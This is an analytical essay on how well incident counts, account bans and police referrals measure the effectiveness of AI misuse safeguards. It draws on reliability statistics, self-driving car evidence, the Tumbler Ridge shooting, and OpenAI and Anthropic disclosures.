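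Clauset and Woodard estimated that, if the number of attacks stayed at its 2007 level, there was a 19–46% chance of another attack of that size somewhere in the world between 2012 and 2021. None happened. The forecast had given that outcome a 54–81% chance, so the quiet decade does little to show whether the forecast was right.

Clauset and Woodard's method suggests a way around rarity by using the many smaller attacks to learn about the largest ones. It needs a large number of small attacks, produced by the same process as the large ones. A statistics journal published the paper with comments from other researchers, some of whom questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and all drawn from one distribution (Paddock, 2013, *Editorial*). Clauset and Woodard accept that this assumption can't be strictly true, but they think it holds well enough worldwide and over decades.

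The assumption that small and large incidents come from the same process would be much harder to defend for AI misuse. Online fraud is common, but nothing suggests that the process behind it also produces biological attacks at a predictable rate. Clauset and Woodard found that chemical and biological attacks have historically been rare at every size, so there are few small ones to learn from. Their method also estimates how often large attacks happen given whatever governments were doing at the time, so it can't show how many more there would have been without those efforts.

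### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced the same statistical problem well before AI developers did. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether testing could show that software was this reliable.

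They considered a tester who watches a program run for a time t₀ without failing and who starts with no idea of its failure rate. For this tester, the probability that the program survives a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The tester should therefore give even odds that the program will run for as long again without failure. The tester would have to watch a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on another billion, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. By the same formula, someone equally ignorant who had seen four years without an AI catastrophe would give even odds on another four, and a 29% chance of another ten.

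Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less over time. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the expected time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures and 1/70 after 130. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so those that remain rarely cause failures and take a long time to find. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A developer that patches jailbreaks as people report them probably has the same problem, since it will tend to see popular tricks before obscure ones.

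A patch can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to become confident that it hadn't was to run the repaired program for a long time. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its filters every 24 hours, so it would never run the same version for longer than a day.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still thought their basic message held. Cheaper computing had made it possible to run far more simulated tests, but much of the doubt had shifted to whether the simulations were realistic. They also rejected the idea, attributed to them by others, that there is one fixed limit to the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how confident one wants to be.

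*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), contains a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

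That is the best case. If the cars do kill people, the company has to wait for about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. At human drivers' death rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure "silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. In the same exchange, Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Jones was answering a different question. Kalra and Paddock wanted to know whether a car was safe enough to put on the road in large numbers, and Jones's method requires putting large numbers on the road first.

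Jones was right that mileage can grow quickly. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The company compares injuries as well as deaths because injuries happen more often. Over its first 220.6 million miles, Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. That works out to about three crashes instead of about fifty, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance.

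AI developers can't easily copy Waymo's method. Every extra taxi drives in traffic and adds to the test, but extra chatbot users add little because almost none of them want to build a weapon. Waymo also knows how often human drivers crash on the same kinds of road. Nobody knows how often catastrophes would happen without safeguards, so the rate of 1 in 20 years in the worked example was an assumption.

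### Adding what was known beforehand

The best reason not to be discouraged by these numbers is that nobody really starts from ignorance. A car company, for example, designs its vehicles with safety systems and tests them in simulation before they go on the road. A Bayesian analysis can include such evidence in its prior, which is how probable each failure rate seemed before the record began. It then updates the prior according to how well each rate predicts the record.

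Zhao and colleagues redid the RAND calculation this way. They considered a company that is 90% confident, before any road tests, that its car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. To avoid adding optimism, they assumed the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that statement. This company needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, to become 95% confident that its car is at least as safe as a human driver. A company that starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

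Most of that difference comes from how confident the two companies were at the start. The first has to move from odds of 9 to 1 in favour to 19 to 1, so it needs a driving record with a likelihood ratio of only about 2. The second starts at 9 to 1 against and needs a ratio of 171. By the same formula, a company that was already 95% confident wouldn't need to drive at all.

The prior can also limit how strong a safety claim the company can support. Zhao and colleagues show that if the company can't justify any prior belief that its car is more than 100 times safer than a human driver, then under their method no number of safe miles will support that claim.

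The record provides even less evidence about catastrophes. Two experts might disagree about the yearly rate of AI-enabled catastrophes, with one thinking it is about 1 in 20 and the other about 1 in 200. Suppose each holds this view about as firmly as if they had seen one catastrophe in that many years. After ten years without a catastrophe, the standard Bayesian update moves the first to 1 in 30 and the second to 1 in 210. Their estimates began a factor of ten apart and are still a factor of seven apart, so they mostly reflect what the experts believed before the ten years began.

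Strigini, who helped develop these methods, agrees that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on the confidence one can have before it. One can still use Bayesian methods, but the argument has to be about the prior, and a strong prior needs strong evidence of its own, such as tests of the safeguard.

Updating a system further weakens the evidence from its past record. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the company then updates its software. If the company is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs another 19 million miles. If it is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. The new version can need more miles than the old one because the company had direct grounds for confidence in the old design, but only a belief that the update did no harm.

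*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) found a similar discount when the car stays the same and only the season changes. In its example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count as about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less evidence.

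An AI developer would struggle to claim even this much. A more capable model gives an attacker more help if its safeguards fail. The developer would therefore need good evidence that the safeguards had improved enough to compensate before it assumed that the new release was no worse.

A record without catastrophes is more useful for predicting a short period ahead than a long one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new type of aircraft. The aircraft might make about a thousand test flights before certification, far too few to support a claim about the hundreds of millions of flights it may eventually make. But together with other evidence about the software, those flights can support a claim about the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they help to justify the next six months with a larger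 fleet. An AI developer could release a model to a few customers and expand in the same way, but it would have to keep the model and its safeguards unchanged long enough to learn from each stage. It would also learn little if the people most likely to attack waited for the wider release.

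## Account bans and police referrals as measures of AI safety

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about whether safeguards work, but AI companies can also track how many accounts they ban and how many users they report to the police. OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Like arrest totals, these figures measure activity, and they have most of the same weaknesses. But an AI company keeps records that no police force has, so it could learn more from its counts than a government can learn from arrests.

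### How a conversation becomes a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that begins with software scanning what users write and how they behave. The software includes classifiers, which are programs trained to sort content into categories such as threatening and harmless, and tools that recognise copies of known files.

When the software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. OpenAI uses people here because software can detect a worrying phrase without determining what the user meant by it; for example, a novelist and someone planning a murder may ask about the same gun.

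If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user, who can appeal. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI doesn't refer most cases to the police, even when the ban was for violence.

In a few cases, staff see signs of serious real-world harm and investigate further, rating the risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon or a date.

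So a dangerous person appears in the referral count only if they discuss their plans with ChatGPT, the software flags the conversation, a reviewer takes it seriously and an investigator judges the danger imminent. OpenAI sets the threshold at each step after the first. If OpenAI changes any of these thresholds, the count changes even if its users are as dangerous as before.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it left out

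On 30 October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, quotes OpenAI's claim that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and notes that the company didn't say which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users it had screened to make them. OpenAI also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so readers couldn't tell whether referrals had risen or fallen.

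OpenAI supported the claim with links to two news stories. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The other story, from a Florida television station, was about a cyberstalking case.

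If those dates are right, police arrested the farmer around 20 June. OpenAI must then have referred him before the third quarter began, so the 200 do not include this referral, which may have saved a child's life.

Neither case resembles the catastrophic misuse that the strictest safeguards are meant to prevent. The total of 200 referrals covers violence in general, so a threat against one person counts as much as a plan to release a pathogen, and readers can't tell whether any of the referrals concerned a biological weapon.

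OpenAI has promised more detail in a Community Safety Report, which it plans to update every six months. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI says it will discuss "the effectiveness of our safeguards" and include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it has not committed to publishing any particular number. Regular referral counts shouldn't be hard to produce, since OpenAI already publishes half-yearly totals for government data requests and child-safety reports on its *Trust & transparency* page.

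But a new safeguard could make the series hard to interpret. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat when someone is fixating on violence. Ending the chat might calm the person down or at least deny them help. It also leaves reviewers with less to read, so referrals could fall even if just as many users were planning attacks.

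### Why the same count can mean success or failure

Suppose that all 200 referrals were correct, meaning that each of those people really was planning serious violence. The number of correct referrals depends on how many planners use the service and on the company's recall, the share of them that it catches:

correct referrals = planners × recall

planners missed = planners × (1 − recall)

Very different situations can produce the same 200 referrals.

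| Planners using the service | Recall | Correct referrals | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| 250 | 80% | 200 | 50 |

A company that catches 20% of 1,000 users planning catastrophic misuse could report the same 200 bans as a company that catches 80% of 250, even though the first misses 800 such users and the second misses 50.

Figures for several quarters wouldn't show whether the safeguards work either. Suppose the company with 1,000 planners reports 400 correct referrals the next quarter. Its recall may have doubled to 40%, so that it now misses 600 people instead of 800. Or the number of planners may have doubled to 2,000 while recall stayed at 20%, so that it now misses 1,600.

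The company could tell these apart if it measured its recall another way, such as by hiring people to pose as planners. But then the recall figure, not the number of referrals, would be the evidence about the safeguard. Dividing the number of referrals by recall would estimate the number of planners, which is useful but measures the threat.

### Finding a few planners among a billion users

Not all referrals will be correct, because serious planners are so rare. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users, of whom 120 are planning serious violence in a given year. That is a base rate of one in ten million. The company's software catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. Then

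true flags = 120 × 0.9 = 108

false flags ≈ 1,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 120,000

The software wrongly flags just one harmless user in 10,000, but only about one flag in 1,100 is for a real planner. For half the flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless user in 11 million.

Sending all 120,000 names to the police would be absurd, but people could feasibly check them. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten full-time reviewers. Suppose reviewers pass 90% of the real planners and 1% of the harmless users on to investigators, who are then equally accurate with the cases they receive.

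| Step | Planners remaining | Harmless users remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | about 1.2 billion |
| Software flags | 108 | 120,000 |
| Reviewers pass on | 97 | 1,200 |
| Investigators refer to police | 87 | 12 |

The company ends up with 99 referrals, 87 of them correct. Base rates are therefore a strong argument against automatic referrals and a weaker one against referrals that people have checked. But each step of checking also misses some of the real planners. If each part of the system catches 90% of the planners who reach it, the system misses 33 of the 120.

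The table also assumes, optimistically, that errors at different steps are independent. The software and the reviewer might both mistake a realistic murder plot in a novel for a real plan, and both might miss a real planner who writes vaguely.

Now suppose the company tells its investigators to be less strict. They then refer 97% of the planners who reach them, but also 20% of the harmless users. Referrals rise from 99 to 334, while the number of planners among them rises only from 87 to 94. Referring seven more planners could be well worth 228 extra police visits to innocent people, particularly if each planner would have killed several others. But someone who saw only the totals might think the company had become more than three times as good at finding dangerous people, or that the threat had more than tripled.

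### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI faced this choice of threshold with an 18-year-old it had banned from ChatGPT. Eight months after the ban, on 10 February 2026, she shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself.

In June 2025 she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, which set off automated alerts, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Israel National News. OpenAI employees debated whether she was a real threat. Some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it.

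O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. Software had detected the attacker's account, and staff had reviewed it for rule violations and a possible police referral. They banned the account but didn't contact the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning". After the authorities released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, writes that she kept using ChatGPT through "various accounts".

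In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a dangerous person, a reviewer agreed, and OpenAI banned her. The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT or prevent the attack, but it would still count as a success if safeguards were judged by the number of actions taken, such as bans.

A referral might not have prevented it either. Eight months beforehand, police would have had some disturbing messages and probably no target or date. They might have visited her, or they might have filed the report without acting on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting law enforcement, Futurism reported.

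The wording of OpenAI's threshold has barely changed since the shooting. In February the company said it referred cases involving an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, according to 1News (2026), and its April post used nearly the same phrase. But staff had begun to apply the threshold differently. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with outside experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, which now allowed for users who never mention a target, means or timing. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. Referral counts from early 2025 and late 2026 would therefore measure different things, even though both would count "imminent and credible" risks.

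"Several months ago" suggests that OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. O'Leary didn't say whether staff had reviewed accounts they had banned under the old criteria. If they had done so in time, they might have referred this account before February.

This case alone doesn't show that the old threshold was too high. The account is famous because of what its owner did later, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If it was one of 1,000 similar accounts and the other owners were all harmless, a rule that caught this attacker would also have sent police to 999 other people. That might still be the right rule. Judging it requires knowing how many such accounts there are, how often their owners turn violent and what police can do about a vague warning, none of which can be learned from the number of referrals.

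Other companies may use different thresholds for referring users to police. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) notes that chatbot companies lack clear legal obligations to report planned violence. Two companies with equally dangerous users and equally good software could therefore report very different numbers of referrals.

### What banned accounts can show

Bans are far more common than referrals, and the number of bans varies widely. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025, 37% fewer, and 1.45 million in the second half, more than twice as many. It seems unlikely that misuse fell by a third and then doubled within a year. Anthropic can also ban people for reasons such as using Claude from a country where it doesn't offer the service, so much of the variation may have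 nothing to do with dangerous users.

Appeals give only a rough idea of how often bans are wrong. About 35,000 of the users Anthropic banned in the first half of 2025 appealed, and about 1,000 of them (3%) won. Around 95% of banned users never appealed, and some of them may have been innocent people who found it easier to open another account or switch to another chatbot.

Anthropic learned more by studying what a small number of banned users did. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's actions to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations. They then scored each user's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the person seemed, how much the model had contributed,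 and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

Most of these users were preparing for attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that 560 of them used AI to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another within a network after breaking in. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

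The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI-assisted attackers are moving towards more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic got better at spotting what attackers do inside a network, it would have found more high-risk users even if attackers had not changed.

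The way Guru and colleagues chose the accounts could have had a similar effect. From the accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned for this kind of activity, they picked 832 that had enough detail to analyse. If investigators wrote fuller notes on serious cases later in the year, the share of serious cases in the sample would have gone up. The fall in phishing and the rise in searches for accounts inside a victim's network do fit with a real change in what attackers wanted from the model. But the sample includes only attackers Anthropic caught, so the study can't show how many attackers Anthropic missed or whether those attackers were more dangerous.

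The study also illustrates why a ban is a poor unit to count. A total of banned accounts gives the same weight to someone who asked for help with a phishing email as to the user with the maximum score of 100, who had run a spying campaign against governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. That user employed 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users employed about as many, and several low-risk users employed more. The campaign differed because its organisers had linked the techniques together so that Claude could carry out much of the work with little human help.

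### Which objections to arrest counts apply to AI

The objection that catastrophic attacks are too rare to count applies fully to AI, though it matters less for common misuse such as fraud.

AI companies, like the police, have no list of the people who are planning attacks, though in principle they are better placed to estimate how many they miss. Police can't inspect a random sample of the population's private plans, but a company can have reviewers read a random sample of the conversations its software did not flag and count the dangerous ones. This would work well for misuse that occurs in one conversation in a thousand. But if planners make up one user in ten million, reviewers would have to check ten million users on average to find one, greatly intruding on everyone's privacy. The logs also contain only what people choose to type into that company's own models.

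Arrest totals change for many reasons, and AI companies' counts of bans and referrals probably change for even more. The number of users grows, new models attract new kinds of misuse, and developers revise their filters far more often than parliaments revise terrorism laws. A better detection tool can also lower the count. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its new classifier for child sexual abuse images would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones.

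Unlike the police, a company can also run last year's classifier on this year's conversations, or this year's classifier on last year's if it has kept them. If the old classifier flags twice as many users as it did a year ago, the change must come from the users, because the classifier is the same. There might still just be more users, or they might word things differently. Guru and colleagues could have used a check like this to find out how much of their trend came from better detection. It wouldn't measure recall, because it can't count attackers whom both classifiers miss.

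Arrests can also provoke a group or attract recruits, but bans are unlikely to, because a stranger's closed account gives people little reason to turn to violence. Displacement is a more serious problem. A terrorist group needs time to replace an arrested bomb-maker, whereas a banned user can try another account or another company's model the same day. A user who opens five accounts and loses them all adds five to the total, so a record number of bans might partly reflect the failure of earlier bans to keep users out. Referrals differ from bans because the police can physically stop someone and search their home for weapons.

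The last objection is that a count tends to rise once it becomes a target. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a target for bans or referrals like the one the FBI had for terrorism disruptions, so this objection is a warning about the future, but the pressure already exists. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting and demanded changes. A company that fails to refer a killer will face public anger, whereas the harm from a needless referral falls mostly on the user and the police. Companies therefore have a reason to refer too many people, and a published total that rises every six months would look like diligence. They also have a reason to keep the number low, since customers may not want a chatbot that reports them. It is hard to say which incentive will prove stronger, so it is hard to correct for either.

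### What the counts are good for

Police referrals can be worth making even if they are not a good measure of safety. If OpenAI's information stopped a man from killing his son, that was reason enough to pass it on.

The counts have uses beyond measuring effectiveness. Users have an interest in knowing how often a company passes private conversations to the police, and the number of referrals shows this directly. Police forces can use that number to plan how many officers they need to handle the reports. A very low number can also be informative. If a company with hundreds of millions of users had never referred anyone, it would almost certainly not be looking for misuse, or would have set its threshold too high for anyone to meet.

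A company can also use its own logs to trace individual failures. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI could see that its software and reviewers had flagged the attacker, that the case had not gone past the decision about whether to refer it to police, and that its system for catching returning users had missed the second account. Each finding suggests a different repair, and staff couldn't have learned any of them from a total.

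The most useful addition to the total number of referrals would be their outcomes. If police told OpenAI that they had found a weapon or a written plan in 60 of 200 cases, at least 60 of the referrals would have concerned something serious. The true number could be higher, because a planner may not have bought a weapon yet. Outcome data would still leave out the planners whom OpenAI missed, but it would be a large improvement on counting every referral as a plot.

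Police could also help estimate how many planners were missed, which the referral count alone doesn't show. Suppose they uncover 50 planners through their own informants and find that all 50 had discussed their plans with ChatGPT. If OpenAI had already referred 10 of them, its recall is about 20%, and 200 correct referrals imply about 1,000 planners. If it had referred 40, its recall is about 80%, and the same 200 referrals imply about 250 planners.

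The estimate is unbiased only if the planners police find are typical of all planners. Careless planners are probably easier for both police and OpenAI to catch, which would make recall higher among the 50 than among planners in general. The method also needs dozens of independent cases. Police might find that many people planning shootings or stabbings, but they find so few plots involving biological weapons that a company could wait decades for enough cases.

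## Where counting incidents does work

Counting catastrophes fails mainly because there are so few of them, so counting should work better for common kinds of misuse. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 scams a year with cloned voices, and a new safeguard cuts this to 500. If the scams are independent, a yearly count that averages N typically varies by about √N (its standard deviation) through chance alone. The difference between the two yearly counts has a standard deviation of √(1,000 + 500), or about 39. The fall of 500 is about 13 times that, far too large to be luck.

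Analysts usually want the number of incidents to change by at least two standard deviations before they rule out chance. A safeguard that prevents a given share of incidents passes that test more easily if the misuse was common to begin with.

| Incidents in the first year | Fall if the safeguard halves them | Fall if it cuts them by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 standard deviations | 0.2 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
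| 1,000 | 12.9 | 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 57.7 | 10.3 |

Counting incidents can detect a halving once there are about 24 incidents a year, and a 10% cut once there are about 760. The 22,364 complaints about AI-related crime that the FBI received in 2025 would be enough to detect either.

This arithmetic assumes that the incidents are independent. If each break-in at a software supplier leads 20 of its customers to report a breach, 1,000 reports represent about 50 break-ins, and halving the number of reports is a fall of about three standard deviations instead of 13.

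Comparing incident counts across years also assumes that people report the same share of incidents each year. If the number of scams stayed the same but victims reported 80% of them last year and 40% this year, the count would halve. A larger count doesn't help here, because it reduces only the error due to chance.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, after several years of frequent hijackings. The economist William Landes used the record up to 1972 to estimate how many hijackings there would have been over the next four years without mandatory screening, assuming that hijackers were no more likely to be caught than in 1972. His estimate was 52 to 78 hijackings, and 11 took place. The low estimate has a standard deviation of about 7, so the actual number was almost six standard deviations below it.

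The fall in hijackings was real, but screening may not explain all of it. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, where many hijackers wanted to go, signed an agreement on punishing or returning them. The two measures began within six weeks of each other, so a simple count of hijackings can't separate their effects.

A count of hijackings also misses displacement to other kinds of attack. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased after airports installed metal detectors.

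Displacement reduces the benefit of a safeguard but doesn't necessarily cancel it. If hijackings fall by 40 and kidnappings rise by 15 as a result, the detectors have still prevented a net 25 attacks. Some attackers have no good second choice. A man who hijacked a plane to get to Cuba would gain nothing from kidnapping a diplomat. But if the new attacks are deadlier than the old ones, a measure can increase deaths even though it reduces the number of attacks.

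An analyst can allow for displacement by counting a wider range of attacks, though this makes the effect harder to detect. Suppose the 1,000 voice-cloning scams were part of 20,000 scams of all kinds. If the safeguard prevents 500 voice-cloning scams and nothing else changes, the total falls by only 2.5 standard deviations. If scammers replace half of those 500 with scams that use forged documents, the total falls by about 1.3 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

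Van Um and Pisoiu note that research on counter-terrorism regularly misses long-term effects, even though terrorist groups learn from their mistakes and adapt. A safeguard might therefore look best in its first year, before attackers find a way around it.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Some AI misuse is common enough that chance has little effect on the counts. American companies that find child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 in the first half of 2025.

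One possible reason is that more people were using ChatGPT. It had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and more than 900 million a year later, according to TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Reports per million weekly users fell by a quarter, from about 188 to about 141. Safeguards might have been deterring abusers, or the newer users might have been less likely to be abusers.

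Better detection could also raise the number of reports. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes two main tools for checking uploads. Hash matching compares a file with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a classifier looks for images that nobody has catalogued yet. OpenAI reports people who upload such material and people who ask the model to create it. If OpenAI improved either tool, reports would rise even if users behaved as before.

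The number of reports also differs from the number of offenders. OpenAI can report the same user or image several times, and it sends extra reports when it learns more about a serious case. Many of the reports concern attempts that its safeguards blocked, so the total doesn't measure how often a model produced abusive material.

National figures have similar problems on a larger scale. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division made 1.1 million of these reports after finding suspected abuse images in data for training models, and its reports contained nothing the police could act on. The other 400,000 or so are still six times the 2024 figure, but only about 7,000 involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images, and more than 133,000 lacked an explanation of how AI was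 involved.

A change in the law can have an even larger effect. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) reports that online platforms made 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after the REPORT Act had made such reports mandatory. NCMEC believes the new figure is closer to the true scale of the crime, so the earlier count was probably far too low.

Detection tools also miss some victims more than others. OpenAI released a new image classifier in November 2026, along with details of its performance. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged "Black", compared with 84.5–90.3% for other racial groups. Some children are therefore less well protected. The number of detected images could also change because different children were being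 abused, even if the total amount of abuse stayed the same.

Publishing a classifier's detection rate makes its count of incidents more useful. If a classifier catches 61% of a certain kind of image and finds 610 of them, there were probably about 1,000. An analyst can make this correction only if the images used to measure the detection rate resemble those that users upload.

Reports from victims don't depend on a company's detection tools. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says more than 5,700 reports came directly from victims in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. The increase could reflect more abuse or more willingness to report it. Many victims are also too young to report anything, or don't know images of them exist.

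### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Companies that suffer a cyberattack can report it without knowing which AI model the attacker used, if any. Their reports therefore don't depend on any one developer's filters, but they are also hard to connect to those filters.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software designed to help organisations test their own defences. With an AI model attached, the software searches for weaknesses quickly, cheaply and without stopping. The NCSC did not consider the weaknesses new, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

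Only three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Unless the officials meant something different, specialists took about two months to notice a rise that had begun in September. A developer that relied on such data would learn late that a safeguard had failed.

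Companies in Japan reported 303 breaches through unauthorised access in September and 830 between 1 and 16 October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). They had reported 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. At September's rate, they would have reported about 160 in those 16 days, so the rate had risen about fivefold.

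The reports are probably not all independent. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) points to attacks through contractors, where one break-in can affect many clients. Even if every break-in had produced 20 reports, the October rise would still be almost five standard deviations. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number of breaches was probably higher.

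The number of people affected is a worse measure than the number of breaches. The total for April to mid-October was about 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population, because many people were victims more than once. Six of the 2,094 breaches each exposed more than 10 million people's data, so adding or removing one breach of that size would noticeably change the total.

The reason the breaches increased is harder to establish. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that the language barrier made Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers until AI removed it. The same outlet's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports concern that hackers had used Chinese-developed AI. These explanations are compatible, but none of them shows how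 many of the 830 breaches a particular developer could have prevented.

Even if OpenAI had introduced perfect safeguards in August, Japanese breaches could still have risen in October. The NCSC found attackers using cheap open models, which people can download and run on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor or ban them. Other attackers bought access from illegal resellers, who let customers use a company's model without their own account. Better safeguards might stop some of these attackers, but might also push them towards open models.

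National data are more useful for checking whether all the safeguards together are keeping up with the threat. They include attackers who have switched to another company's model and no longer appear in the first company's logs. If hacking attempts in a company's logs fall by half while breaches nationwide increase fivefold, the company may have protected its own model without making anyone much safer.

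Investigators could estimate the share of breaches that involved one developer's model by studying a random sample. Suppose they examined 100 of the 830 breaches, recovered the attackers' tools, and asked developers to look for matching activity in their logs. If 30 had involved the same developer's model, its share would be about 30%, give or take nine percentage points. The estimate would be too low if many attackers left no trace of the model they used. The developer also couldn't have prevented all the breaches in its share, since some of those attackers would have succeeded with another model.

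Even this method depends on someone noticing the attack. The NCSC says that current AI attack tools are "noisy", which makes them easy to detect, but that future ones may be stealthier. Reported attacks could then fall while successful attacks increased.

### Better ways to count

A company can avoid some of these problems by reading a random sample of conversations, including those that its filters didn't flag. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a scam, a sample of 100,000 should contain about 100 scams, with a standard deviation of 10. If the next sample, taken after the company introduces a safeguard, contains 50, the fall is about four times the standard deviation of the difference between the two samples. At a minute per conversation, each sample would take one person about a year to read.

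Unlike the number of flags or bans, this estimate doesn't change when the company adjusts its filters, as long as reviewers apply the same standard before and after. The sample also shows what the filters miss. If the filters flagged 70 of the 100 scams in the sample, their recall is about 70%.

However, reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly labeled one harmless conversation in 1,000 as a scam, the first sample would appear to contain about 200 scams and the second about 150. A safeguard that had halved the number of scams would then seem to have reduced it by a quarter.

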